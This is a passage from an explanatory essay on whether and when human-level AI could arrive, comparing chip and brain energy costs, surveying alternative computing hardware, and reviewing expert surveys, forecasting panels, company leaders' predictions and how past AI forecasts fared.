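These costs leave out cooling, staff and training, and assume that every chip always runs at full speed. If the chips ran at only a third of that speed, the costs would triple. Even then, an AI worker that needed 10¹⁵ operations a second would be far cheaper than most human labour in rich countries. One that needed 10¹⁷ would cost about as much as a well-paid professional if the chips ran at full speed, and three times as much if they ran at a third of it. Present chips would be far too inefficient only if AGI needed much more computing than Carlsmith expects. Electricity makes up only about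 a tenth of the total cost, so doubling the chips' energy efficiency without making them cheaper would save very little per worker.

Energy per task is a more direct comparison than energy per second, because machines and people work at different speeds. A free chatbot takes about 0.6 watt-hours to answer a 100-word message, including a share of the energy used to develop the model, according to *What you need to know about AI energy use* (Ostrovsky, 2026). A brain uses that much in 108 seconds, less time than most people would need to write a thoughtful reply. The International Energy Agency's *Key questions on energy and AI* (2026) puts an agent's request with reasoning at around 50 watt-hours, as much as a brain uses in two and a half hours. An agent that finished a half-day job in one such request would use less energy than the brain of the person it replaced, but one that needed a hundred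 requests would use far more. These comparisons leave out the energy used by the rest of the person's body and, probably, to heat an office.

The brain looks most energy-efficient, compared with today's chips, when it comes to learning. A brain uses about 3.5 megawatt-hours in twenty years. Ostrovsky estimates that training a recent leading language model takes about 10²⁶ operations. At Colossus 2's peak efficiency, that would use at least 24,000 megawatt-hours, nearly 7,000 times as much as the brain. Companies also use many times more computing on experiments and failed models than on the final training run. But they can copy a trained model, while every person has to learn from the beginning. Divided among a million copies, the 24,000 megawatt-hours for the final run come to 24 kilowatt-hours each, less than 1% of what a brain uses in twenty years.

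### How fast efficiency is improving

Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026) reports that leading chips become roughly 40% more energy-efficient each year, doubling in efficiency about every two years. Nvidia's specifications suggest slower progress for 16-bit work, with the efficiency of a whole data centre rising nearly threefold since 2022, or about 30% a year. This estimate compares the H100 with Vera Rubin. Because the Vera Rubin figure covers a whole data centre and the H100 figure covers only the chip, the estimate relies on a finding in Epoch AI's *AI energy use* that such chips account for about 40% of a data centre's power.

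Chipmakers got some of their past efficiency gains by using less precise numbers. AI developers have moved from 32 bits per number to 8 or 4, and Epoch AI thinks they have little or no room to go lower. Future gains will therefore have to come mainly from better transistors, wiring and chip designs.

The transistor ceiling is probably too far away to prevent AGI by 2036. If the ceiling is 207 times the efficiency of the H100, released in 2022, chips would reach it in about 2038 by improving 40% a year, or about 2042 at 30%. If the true ceiling is a fifth as high, they would reach it in about 2033 at 40% a year. Reaching the ceiling would stop chips from becoming more efficient, but companies could still build more of them and write better programs.

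Better software has recently saved more energy than better chips have. The IEA's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* says that the energy used for a given AI task has fallen at least tenfold a year. If chips contributed a factor of 1.4 to that, software and other changes contributed a factor of about seven. But these savings apply to tasks that AI could already do, and companies have used much of the gain to run larger models on harder tasks.

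Chipmakers' own performance claims are best treated as optimistic. Nvidia advertises up to ten times more text per megawatt from Vera Rubin than from its earlier GB200 system, but the comparison uses one model and settings that Nvidia chose. Nvidia also quotes a 4-bit speed of 2 × 10²¹ operations a second for the whole site, but this relies on "sparse" calculations, in which the chip skips multiplications by zero. Without them, the speed is 1.4 × 10²¹ operations a second.

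### What could run short before 2030

Total power is a more immediate problem than efficiency. Epoch AI estimates that the world's AI data centres had a capacity of about 30 gigawatts at the end of 2025. At roughly a kilowatt for each 10¹⁵ operations a second, that could run about 30 million human-level systems if each needs the amount of computation in the middle of Carlsmith's range, but only 300,000 if each needs the amount at the top. A shortage of electricity would therefore limit how many systems could run at once before it prevented anyone from running one. It could still delay the first system by slowing training and experiments.

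The IEA's *Data centre electricity use surged in 2025* projects that data centres will double their electricity use by 2030 and that AI-focused centres will triple theirs. Ostrovsky calculates that AI data centres in the United States alone could demand 100 gigawatts by 2030 if recent trends continue, compared with an average of 120 gigawatts for all of American industry in 2025.

Getting connected to the grid is often harder than generating the electricity. According to the IEA's *Global electricity demand is set to grow strongly to 2030*, more than 2,500 gigawatts of projects are waiting for connections worldwide, including wind farms, solar farms, batteries and data centres. Better use of existing lines and more flexible rules could make room for up to 1,600 gigawatts of these projects in the near term. The IEA also lists gas turbines, transformers and new transmission lines among the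 bottlenecks.

Companies can avoid some of these delays by generating their own power. Ostrovsky notes that xAI, the company behind Colossus 2, used gas turbines to get a 140-megawatt data centre running in 122 days. Such turbines can pollute the air nearby. Data centres could also switch off briefly when other demand peaks. If they cut their yearly energy use by 0.25% in this way, the American grid could support another 76 gigawatts of demand, though operators would have to solve some hard technical problems first. Ostrovsky thinks supply will probably keep up, because companies that can afford the chips can also afford expensive electricity.

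Individual sites may grow more slowly. Since mid-2024 the record for the most powerful AI data centre has doubled every ten months. At that rate, it would reach about 3,600 megawatts in spring 2028, but the largest site Epoch AI tracks, Microsoft's Fairwater in Wisconsin, should reach only 2,263 megawatts by then. Other companies may start larger projects before then, and a developer can train one model across several sites linked by optical fibre.

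Memory may matter as much as electricity. AI chips need high-bandwidth memory, which three companies make, and Epoch AI considers it perhaps the tightest constraint on chip production in late 2025. The Taiwanese company TSMC then joins the memory to the processor, a step called advanced packaging, which the IEA also counts as a bottleneck. Storing one byte for each of a brain's synapses would take 100 to 1,000 terabytes, about as much high-bandwidth memory as 350 to 3,500 Vera Rubin processors have. AGI may need far less. The models Nvidia uses in its comparisons have up to 10 trillion adjustable numbers, a tenth or less of the number of synapses in a brain, and one stored copy can serve many users at once.

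### Hardware that works differently

If chips reached the efficiency limit that Ho and colleagues estimate, the power needed for 10¹⁷ operations a second would fall from 85 kilowatts to about 400 watts. For 10²¹ operations a second, it would fall from 850 megawatts to about 4 megawatts, which is still far too much for an AI doing one ordinary worker's job. So AGI would need a different kind of hardware only in the unlikely case that it required computing on that scale, or something else that ordinary chips do very inefficiently. Otherwise, different hardware would just make AGI cheaper. Every leading AI product still runs on digital chips.

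Today's chips waste much of their energy moving numbers around. According to Ho and colleagues, a 16-bit operation takes about 0.15 picojoules (trillionths of a joule), while fetching one bit from ordinary main memory takes about 5 picojoules. Fetching a 16-bit number therefore takes over 500 times as much energy as using it once. Chips save energy by using each number many times after fetching it, but they can't always do so.

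Analogue in-memory computing avoids moving numbers between memory and processor by calculating where they are stored. Each number is stored as the conductance of a tiny component. By Ohm's law, the current through the component is its conductance multiplied by the voltage across it, and currents that flow into the same wire add up. If conductances of 2 and 5 microsiemens receive 0.3 and 0.1 volts, the wire carries 0.6 + 0.5 = 1.1 microamps, so two multiplications and an addition happen at once. Carlsmith cites an estimate that an 8-bit multiplication takes 4 to 8 analogue transistors or about 3,000 digital ones. Researchers have run small speech and image recognition networks this way. Analogue computing saves much less energy than these transistor counts suggest, because noise distorts the currents and the chip has to convert them back into digital numbers. This hardware could make large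 models cheaper to run, but it does the same multiplications as a digital chip, so AGI wouldn't need it.

Neuromorphic chips copy another feature of the brain. Their artificial neurons send signals only when something changes, so inactive parts use little power. Each neuron also has its memory nearby. Most of these chips use ordinary transistors, and they have done small tasks such as recognising gestures and smells. The possible power saving depends on how much of a network can stay inactive. Carlsmith quotes the chip company Cerebras as saying that ordinary hardware wastes 50 to 98% of its multiplications on zeros, which would mean a 2- to 50-fold saving. Cerebras sells chips designed to avoid this waste, so the upper figure is probably optimistic. Digital chips such as Nvidia's can also skip some of these multiplications.

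A photonic chip calculates with light. It splits laser light among narrow channels, and where the channels meet, the waves reinforce or cancel each other. Engineers can adjust the channels so that the light coming out represents the product of a matrix and a list of numbers. Prototypes have run small neural networks. Light loses very little energy on the way, but producing and detecting it takes power, and the results usually have to return to electronic memory. Optical parts are also bulky, because the light has a wavelength of about a micrometre, ten times the spacing between transistors on an H100. Light is more obviously useful for carrying data between chips, where sending one bit electrically takes 1 to 10 picojoules. Using light there would relieve a serious bottleneck, but it wouldn't change what a model can do.

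Thermodynamic computing uses the thermal noise that other chips have to overcome. A physical system at temperature T spends time in each state in proportion to exp(−E/kT), where E is the energy of the state. If engineers arrange the energies so that good answers have low E, the system produces random samples that favour good answers. Small prototypes have sampled from simple probability distributions and solved small problems in linear algebra. This approach could suit programs that need many random samples, such as some image generators. Most of a language model's computation is matrix multiplication, and very little is choosing words at random, so developers would have to redesign the model to benefit much. Digital chips can also generate random numbers, so the advantage would again be efficiency.

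Reversible computing is the only one of these approaches aimed directly at the Landauer limit. A reversible adder takes a and b and outputs both a + b and a, so b can be recovered by subtraction and no information is lost. The circuits also have to reuse their electrical energy. Charging a capacitor abruptly through a resistance R wastes ½CV², where C is now its total capacitance, but charging it steadily over a much longer time t wastes only about (RC/t) × CV². If t is 100 times RC, the loss falls fiftyfold. Slower charging makes the circuits slower, so a company would need more chips to do the same work in the same time. Engineers have built working test circuits, but nothing close to an AI accelerator.

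In theory, reversible programs need only modestly more time and circuitry than ordinary ones. But the physicist Jess Riedel told Carlsmith that avoiding erasures isn't worthwhile as long as chips lose thousands of times kT per operation for other reasons. Reversible hardware would become important if ordinary chips approached their efficiency limit and AGI still used too much power. Michael Frank, a specialist in reversible computing, thinks some of the brain's processes may be nearly reversible. If so, the brain could be doing more computing than one would infer from its 7 × 10²¹ erasures a second, and ordinary chips might need a great deal of energy to imitate it.

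Quantum computers use superposition and interference to solve certain problems in far fewer steps. They have simulated small quantum systems and sampled from random quantum circuits. Researchers chose these tasks partly because they are hard for ordinary computers. Nobody has shown a comparable advantage for training or running a large language model, and loading the large amount of training data into a quantum computer could take up the time saved. AGI might need a quantum computer if human thinking depended on large superpositions in the brain that ordinary computers could simulate only very slowly, and if no other program on an ordinary computer could do the same work.

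## What surveys and forecasters say about timing

Predicting when AGI will arrive from trends in software, chips and electricity requires judging which trends will continue, and surveys collect such judgements. The AI pioneer Donald Michie ran an early survey at a London lecture series in 1972. Most respondents thought human-level machine intelligence would take 50 years or more, according to *Forecasting Transformative AI* (2019). Forty years later, experts surveyed by Müller and Bostrom (2016), in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, typically gave it a 50% chance of arriving by a date between 2040 and 2050, and a 90% chance by 2075.

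### AI researchers

AI Impacts, the group behind the survey of 2,778 researchers in 2023, has put nearly the same questions to authors at leading AI conferences four times. Each person gives three dates with probabilities. AI Impacts fits a smooth curve to each person's answers, averages the curves, and finds the year when the average reaches 50%. The latest answers date from December 2024, but AI Impacts published them only in September 2026. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) reports them, and Grace and colleagues give the earlier ones:

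| Asked in | 50% chance that machines can do every task better and more cheaply | 50% chance that they can do every occupation better and more cheaply | Gap in years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2136 | 75 |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 |
| 2024 | 2042 | 2098 | 56 |

Part of the gap probably comes from a step in the occupations question. Before giving a date for all occupations, people had to think of a job that would be among the last to be automated and estimate when machines could do it. That made it hard to give an earlier date for all occupations. People answering the tasks question did not have to look for the hardest task. Also, only the tasks question included an instruction to assume that science would continue without major disruption.

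Both questions set a higher standard than AGI because they include physical work and require machines to be cheaper as well as better. A researcher who expected AGI in 2035 and good robot plumbers in 2060 should have answered 2060 to both.

A smaller change in wording also had a large effect. In 2023 AI Impacts asked half the respondents when the chance of machines doing every task would reach 50%, and asked the other half how likely this was within 10, 20 or 50 years. Answers to the first version put the 50% point 17 years away, while answers to the second put it 34 years away. That difference is more than three times the change between the 2023 and 2024 rounds, so the exact dates mean little. The shift from 2061 to 2042 is better evidence that opinion has changed, because the questions stayed almost the same.

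Only about 10% of the researchers AI Impacts contacted in 2024 replied. AI Impacts' *FAQ* argues that people worried about AI don't dominate the survey, since the invitations don't mention risk and respondents get paid. In 2023, people with first degrees from Asia were less likely to reply and expected human-level AI sooner, so a representative sample would probably have given a slightly earlier date. The survey may also miss many researchers at the leading companies, which now publish less at conferences. A more serious weakness is that only 7.6% of the 2023 respondents had thought extensively about when machines might become smarter than people, and technical skill, such as knowing how to improve an image classifier, doesn't make someone good at predicting the whole field.

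### Mixed panels and forecasting sites

The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) surveys computer scientists, people in industry, economists, policy researchers and "superforecasters", who have done unusually well in forecasting tournaments. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) describes a round that ran from 20 April to 11 May. Panelists were asked how likely it was that, before 2100, "more than 50% of LEAP panelists will agree" that AGI exists, and in what year this would happen if it did.

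AGI here means a commercially available system that can outperform "the 90th percentile professional human employee in every primarily non-physical occupation", judged by 2025 performance, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in that job. Running it must cost "no more than 5x the cost of equivalent human labor".

The median expert gave an 80% chance that the panel would agree on this before 2100. Assuming it does, the experts' median forecast was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Superforecasters also gave 80%, and their median forecast was 2047.

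The headline date of 2050 leaves out the 20% chance that human-level AI doesn't arrive this century. Multiplying the medians gives a rough estimate of a 20% chance by 2039 and 40% by 2050, passing 50% in about 2057. The experts' answers imply a probability somewhat below 20% for AGI by 2036.

That is probably too low an estimate for human-level AI in the ordinary sense. LEAP's definition requires a system to beat nine out of ten professionals in every office job, so a system as good as the median worker in most of them would not qualify. The question is also about what panelists will say, and they might be slow to agree. Readers of the Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* had objected that an earlier question of this kind did not measure plain probabilities, and the Institute corrected its description of the results. The panel also answered months before Astra mastered ARC-AGI-3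 and before the proof of the Riemann hypothesis.

Metaculus, a website that combines predictions from the public, gives an earlier date. According to 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines*, its forecasters in February 2026 gave AGI a 25% chance by 2029 and a 50% chance by 2033. To count, a single system has to do four things:

- pass a two-hour Turing test against judges who are trying to expose it and can send text, pictures and sound;
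- control a robot that assembles a complicated model car from instructions;
- score at least 75% in every subject of a broad multiple-choice exam, and 90% on average;
- solve 90% of a set of interview-level programming problems at the first attempt.

80,000 Hours, a careers charity that encourages people to work on the risks of AI, thinks this list is both too strict and too lenient. Robotics lags behind other abilities, so AI might do most remote jobs before it could build the car. But nothing on the list requires months of work or an original idea. Metaculus also seems to attract people who are unusually interested in AI.

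In 2020, the Metaculus median was about 50 years away. By 2023 it had fallen to 2039, and by 2025 to 2031, but it then rose by two years. Groups also disagree when they use the same definition. In 2022, 33 superforecasters using the Metaculus definition gave a 25% chance by about 2048. The next year Samotsvety, a team of very successful forecasters who had studied AI more closely, gave about 28% by 2030. ChatGPT came out between the two forecasts, but Samotsvety also started with more interest in AI. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) notes that prediction markets and models based on computing power also have central estimates in the 2030s, earlier than the big surveys of researchers.

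Betting markets on AGI have to decide who may declare that it exists. TechBullion's *AGI Predictions Have Compressed from 2060 to 2033 in Six Years* (2026) reports that in January traders on Kalshi gave OpenAI a 40% chance of achieving AGI by 2030. In September, Greg Brockman said he personally believed OpenAI had reached it. After that remark, such a price may reflect how traders interpret the contract as much as what they expect from the technology.

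### Doubts about present methods

Many researchers doubt that today's methods will lead to AGI, which can sound like support for Penrose. In the best-known survey on this, published by AAAI (2025), a scientific society for AI researchers, 76% of respondents thought that "scaling up current AI approaches" was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI. The sample was 475 people, 67% of them academics and 19% from companies, according to *Teun van der Weij's Shortform*.

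The question was about methods, so somebody who thinks AI needs a better way to learn from experience, or a different kind of neural network, would answer "unlikely" without doubting that ordinary chips are enough. The Decoder's *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI* adds that over 60% expected human-like reasoning to need symbolic AI, which works with explicit rules and logic. Symbolic programs have run on digital computers since the 1950s and don't need non-computable physics.

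The meaning of "current approaches" also changes over time. Respondents answered before March 2025, and developers have since changed how they train models and the software they put around them. The survey doesn't show whether respondents would call the newest systems scaled-up versions of the old ones.

Between 1 and 9 October 2026, the news site Cybernews asked more directly than earlier surveys about a missing discovery, polling 103 people who had published or contributed to AI papers. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports that 52.4% thought AGI needed a fundamental breakthrough, 19.4% thought present methods were enough, and 26.2% thought they might be. Cybernews defined AGI as a system that handles a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person, including tasks it was not trained for.

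The same people gave surprisingly early dates for AGI. Of the 103 respondents, 22.3% said it already existed, 24.3% expected it within two years, and 19.4% expected it in three to five. Those groups total 68 people, and 54 respondents said AGI needed a breakthrough, so at least 19 must have both given one of these early dates and said a breakthrough was needed. They evidently had in mind something that could happen soon or had already happened, such as a new training method. The poll is small, and Cybernews may not have reached a typical group of researchers, but it shows that a person can believe both that AGI needs a breakthrough and that it is near.

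None of these surveys included a question on whether AGI needs undiscovered physics or non-computable processes. Only 3.9% of the Cybernews respondents said AGI could not be built, but that figure doesn't measure support for Penrose, who thinks a device that used the missing physics might be intelligent. LEAP puts a loose upper limit on the chance experts could assign to missing physics preventing AGI. An expert who sees an 80% chance of AGI before 2100 leaves 20% for everything that could prevent it, including wars, bans, a panel that can't agree, and failure to discover the necessary physics in time.

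### Company leaders and their critics

People who run AI companies tend to give earlier dates than the panels do. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) found that most of its panel's forecasts were far more modest than the leaders' warnings of imminent superintelligence. The leaders see unreleased models, but they also need to attract investors, customers and staff.

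Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind has changed his forecast the most. In March 2025 he expected AGI in five to ten years, according to StartupCafe's *Director general Google DeepMind*. He still said five to ten years in January 2026, so his date had slipped by nearly a year. Around the end of May he said 2030, give or take a year, and in October he said two to three years, which means 2028 or 2029. In January he defined AGI as having all human cognitive abilities, including those needed to invent a theory like general relativity or a new style of art, as well as physical skill. If he still means all of that, the change since January is very large. Tom's Guide reports that he admitted using urgent language partly to make governments and economists take AI more seriously.

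Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, has barely changed his forecast. Kanchwala reports that in January 2025 Amodei predicted AI "better than almost all humans at almost all tasks" within two to three years. A year later he still thought AGI might come by 2027, according to TechBullion. His wording is close to what people usually mean by human-level AI, so his forecast is easier to judge than most.

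Sam Altman of OpenAI has become less willing to name a date. *Sir Demis Hassabis vs Sir Demis Hassabis* (Marcus, 2026) quotes an interviewer who said Altman had told him that AGI was "underdefined" and that he wished everyone would agree it had already passed and start talking about superintelligence. Hassabis answered that nobody should turn AGI into a marketing term. Both men sell AI, and each has a commercial interest in his position, because a loose definition makes it easier for a company to announce success and a rival that hasn't done so benefits from a stricter one.

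Daniel Kokotajlo, who left OpenAI and now leads the AI Futures Project, doesn't sell models, but his reputation depends partly on having warned that AGI was close. *Former OpenAI Researcher Pushes AGI Back to 2034* (Voss, 2026) says that in January Kokotajlo moved his median for AGI from 2027 to 2034, while JLW Newsletter's *AGI Forecasting* says the median forecast of *AI 2027* slipped only to 2030. The two may refer to different milestones, and neither is a strong source for the exact year. Kokotajlo and his colleagues have since moved their forecasts earlier, and in November they thought an AI able to replace a company's research staff would probably arrive in 2027. This milestone differs from AGI because such a system could still be poor at other work.

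Yann LeCun disagrees about how AI should be designed. According to JLW Newsletter's *AGI Timelines*, he thinks language models are the wrong basis for human-level AI and that more computing power won't fix them. He dislikes the term AGI because he thinks human intelligence is itself specialised. He also has a stake in the debate, since he co-founded a company to build the kind of world-predicting system he recommends.

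Gary Marcus responded to Hassabis's two forecasts by writing that "we won't see AGI this decade". He accepts Hassabis's strict definition from January and said he was entirely with the "more conservative" Hassabis, whose forecast was 2031 to 2036. Marcus may have meant only that AGI will not come before 2031. Even so, he is one of the industry's best-known critics, and his forecast is consistent with AGI by 2036. He has a public reputation as a sceptic to defend, as well as a bet with Miles Brundage.

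### Forecasts that came due

Predictions of human-level AI itself have a poor record. In 1965 Herbert Simon, a founder of the field, predicted that machines would be able to do any work a man could do within twenty years. Michie's respondents, who mostly said 50 years or more, did much better. Recent leaders have made the same mistake as Simon over shorter periods. Elon Musk predicted AGI by 2025, then by 2026, and in January 2026 he predicted it "by year-end".

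AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026), an anonymous website, had settled five prominent predictions by September. The only success was that AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. The four failures were all too early:

| Who | Prediction |
|---|---|
| Geoffrey Hinton | AI would make radiologists obsolete by 2021 |
| Dario Amodei | AI would write 90% of code in 2025 |
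| Elon Musk | AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025 |
| Sam Altman | AI agents would join the workforce in 2025 |

The site features the most attention-grabbing predictions, and bold predictions fail more often, so a success rate of one in five is weak evidence of how accurate careful forecasters are.

Researchers have also often underestimated how fast AI would progress. In 2022 they expected AI to write simple Python programs in about 2027, but it could do so by 2023 or 2024. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that both experts and superforecasters underestimated progress on three well-known tests, including tests of mathematics and general knowledge. Smith (2026), in *AI100 Longitudinal Study Examines How AI Has Entered the Mainstream*, quotes an international panel's conclusion that few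 people five years ago predicted where AI would be now.

Forecasters made their biggest errors about mathematics. Researchers in the 2023 survey expected AI to write a bestselling novel about 20 years before it could produce publishable theorems or solve a long-standing open problem. In 2025 the median LEAP expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem by 2040. That happened about a year later with the Riemann hypothesis, one of the seven problems. This doesn't make the 60% forecast wrong, but the experts evidently expected a much longer wait.

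Researchers also came to think that many of their earlier forecasts were too optimistic. AI Impacts asked about 18 milestones in both 2016 and 2023, and the expected date moved later for 15 of them, even though the date for machines doing every task moved earlier. Forecasts have tended to give dates that were too early for AI doing whole jobs, as with Hinton's forecast about radiologists, and too late for AI passing tests with definite answers. AGI involves both kinds of ability, so there is no simple way to use this record to correct a forecast of its date.

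Forecasters did better when they looked only a year ahead. The AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* describes a survey about 2025 in which the combined forecast was about right on benchmark scores but too low on AI companies' revenue. The respondents' median date for AI better than humans at every cognitive task was 2030. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* found that people who expected such AI by 2030 did no better than people who expected it later, so the respondents' accuracy about 2025 doesn't support the 2030 date.

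Two people can predict the same benchmark scores and disagree about what those scores imply about real work. Epoch AI contrasts Eli Lifland, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, with Ege Erdil, who co-founded the AI company Mechanize and has argued that AGI is several decades away. Erdil may expect equally fast progress on benchmarks but think that a model can pass them and still be a long way from doing people's jobs. Forecasts of what AI will do in real workplaces could settle that disagreement, but better benchmark forecasts won't.

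Some predictions are too vague to score. Investor Nathan Benaich's *State of AI Report 2026*, published in October, ends its nine predictions for the next year with "AGI 2027". Lee (2026), in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까*, points out that the report doesn't define AGI, although Benaich normally scores his own predictions each year. He counted two of the previous ten as correct, five as partly correct and three as wrong.

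LEAP's forecasts about software tasks will be much easier to check. In spring 2026 the median expert expected AI to succeed at 80% of eight-hour tasks on METR's test by 2030, the median superforecaster by 2028 and the median member of the public by 2037. All three groups expected the longest 80% time horizon, the task length at which a model succeeds 80% of the time, to be between three and four hours at the end of 2026. Claude Mythos Preview reached that range on 8 May, before the survey closed. If time horizons keep doubling at either of METR's rates, a model should reach eight hours by about the beginning of 2027. The median expert's forecast would then be roughly three years too late.
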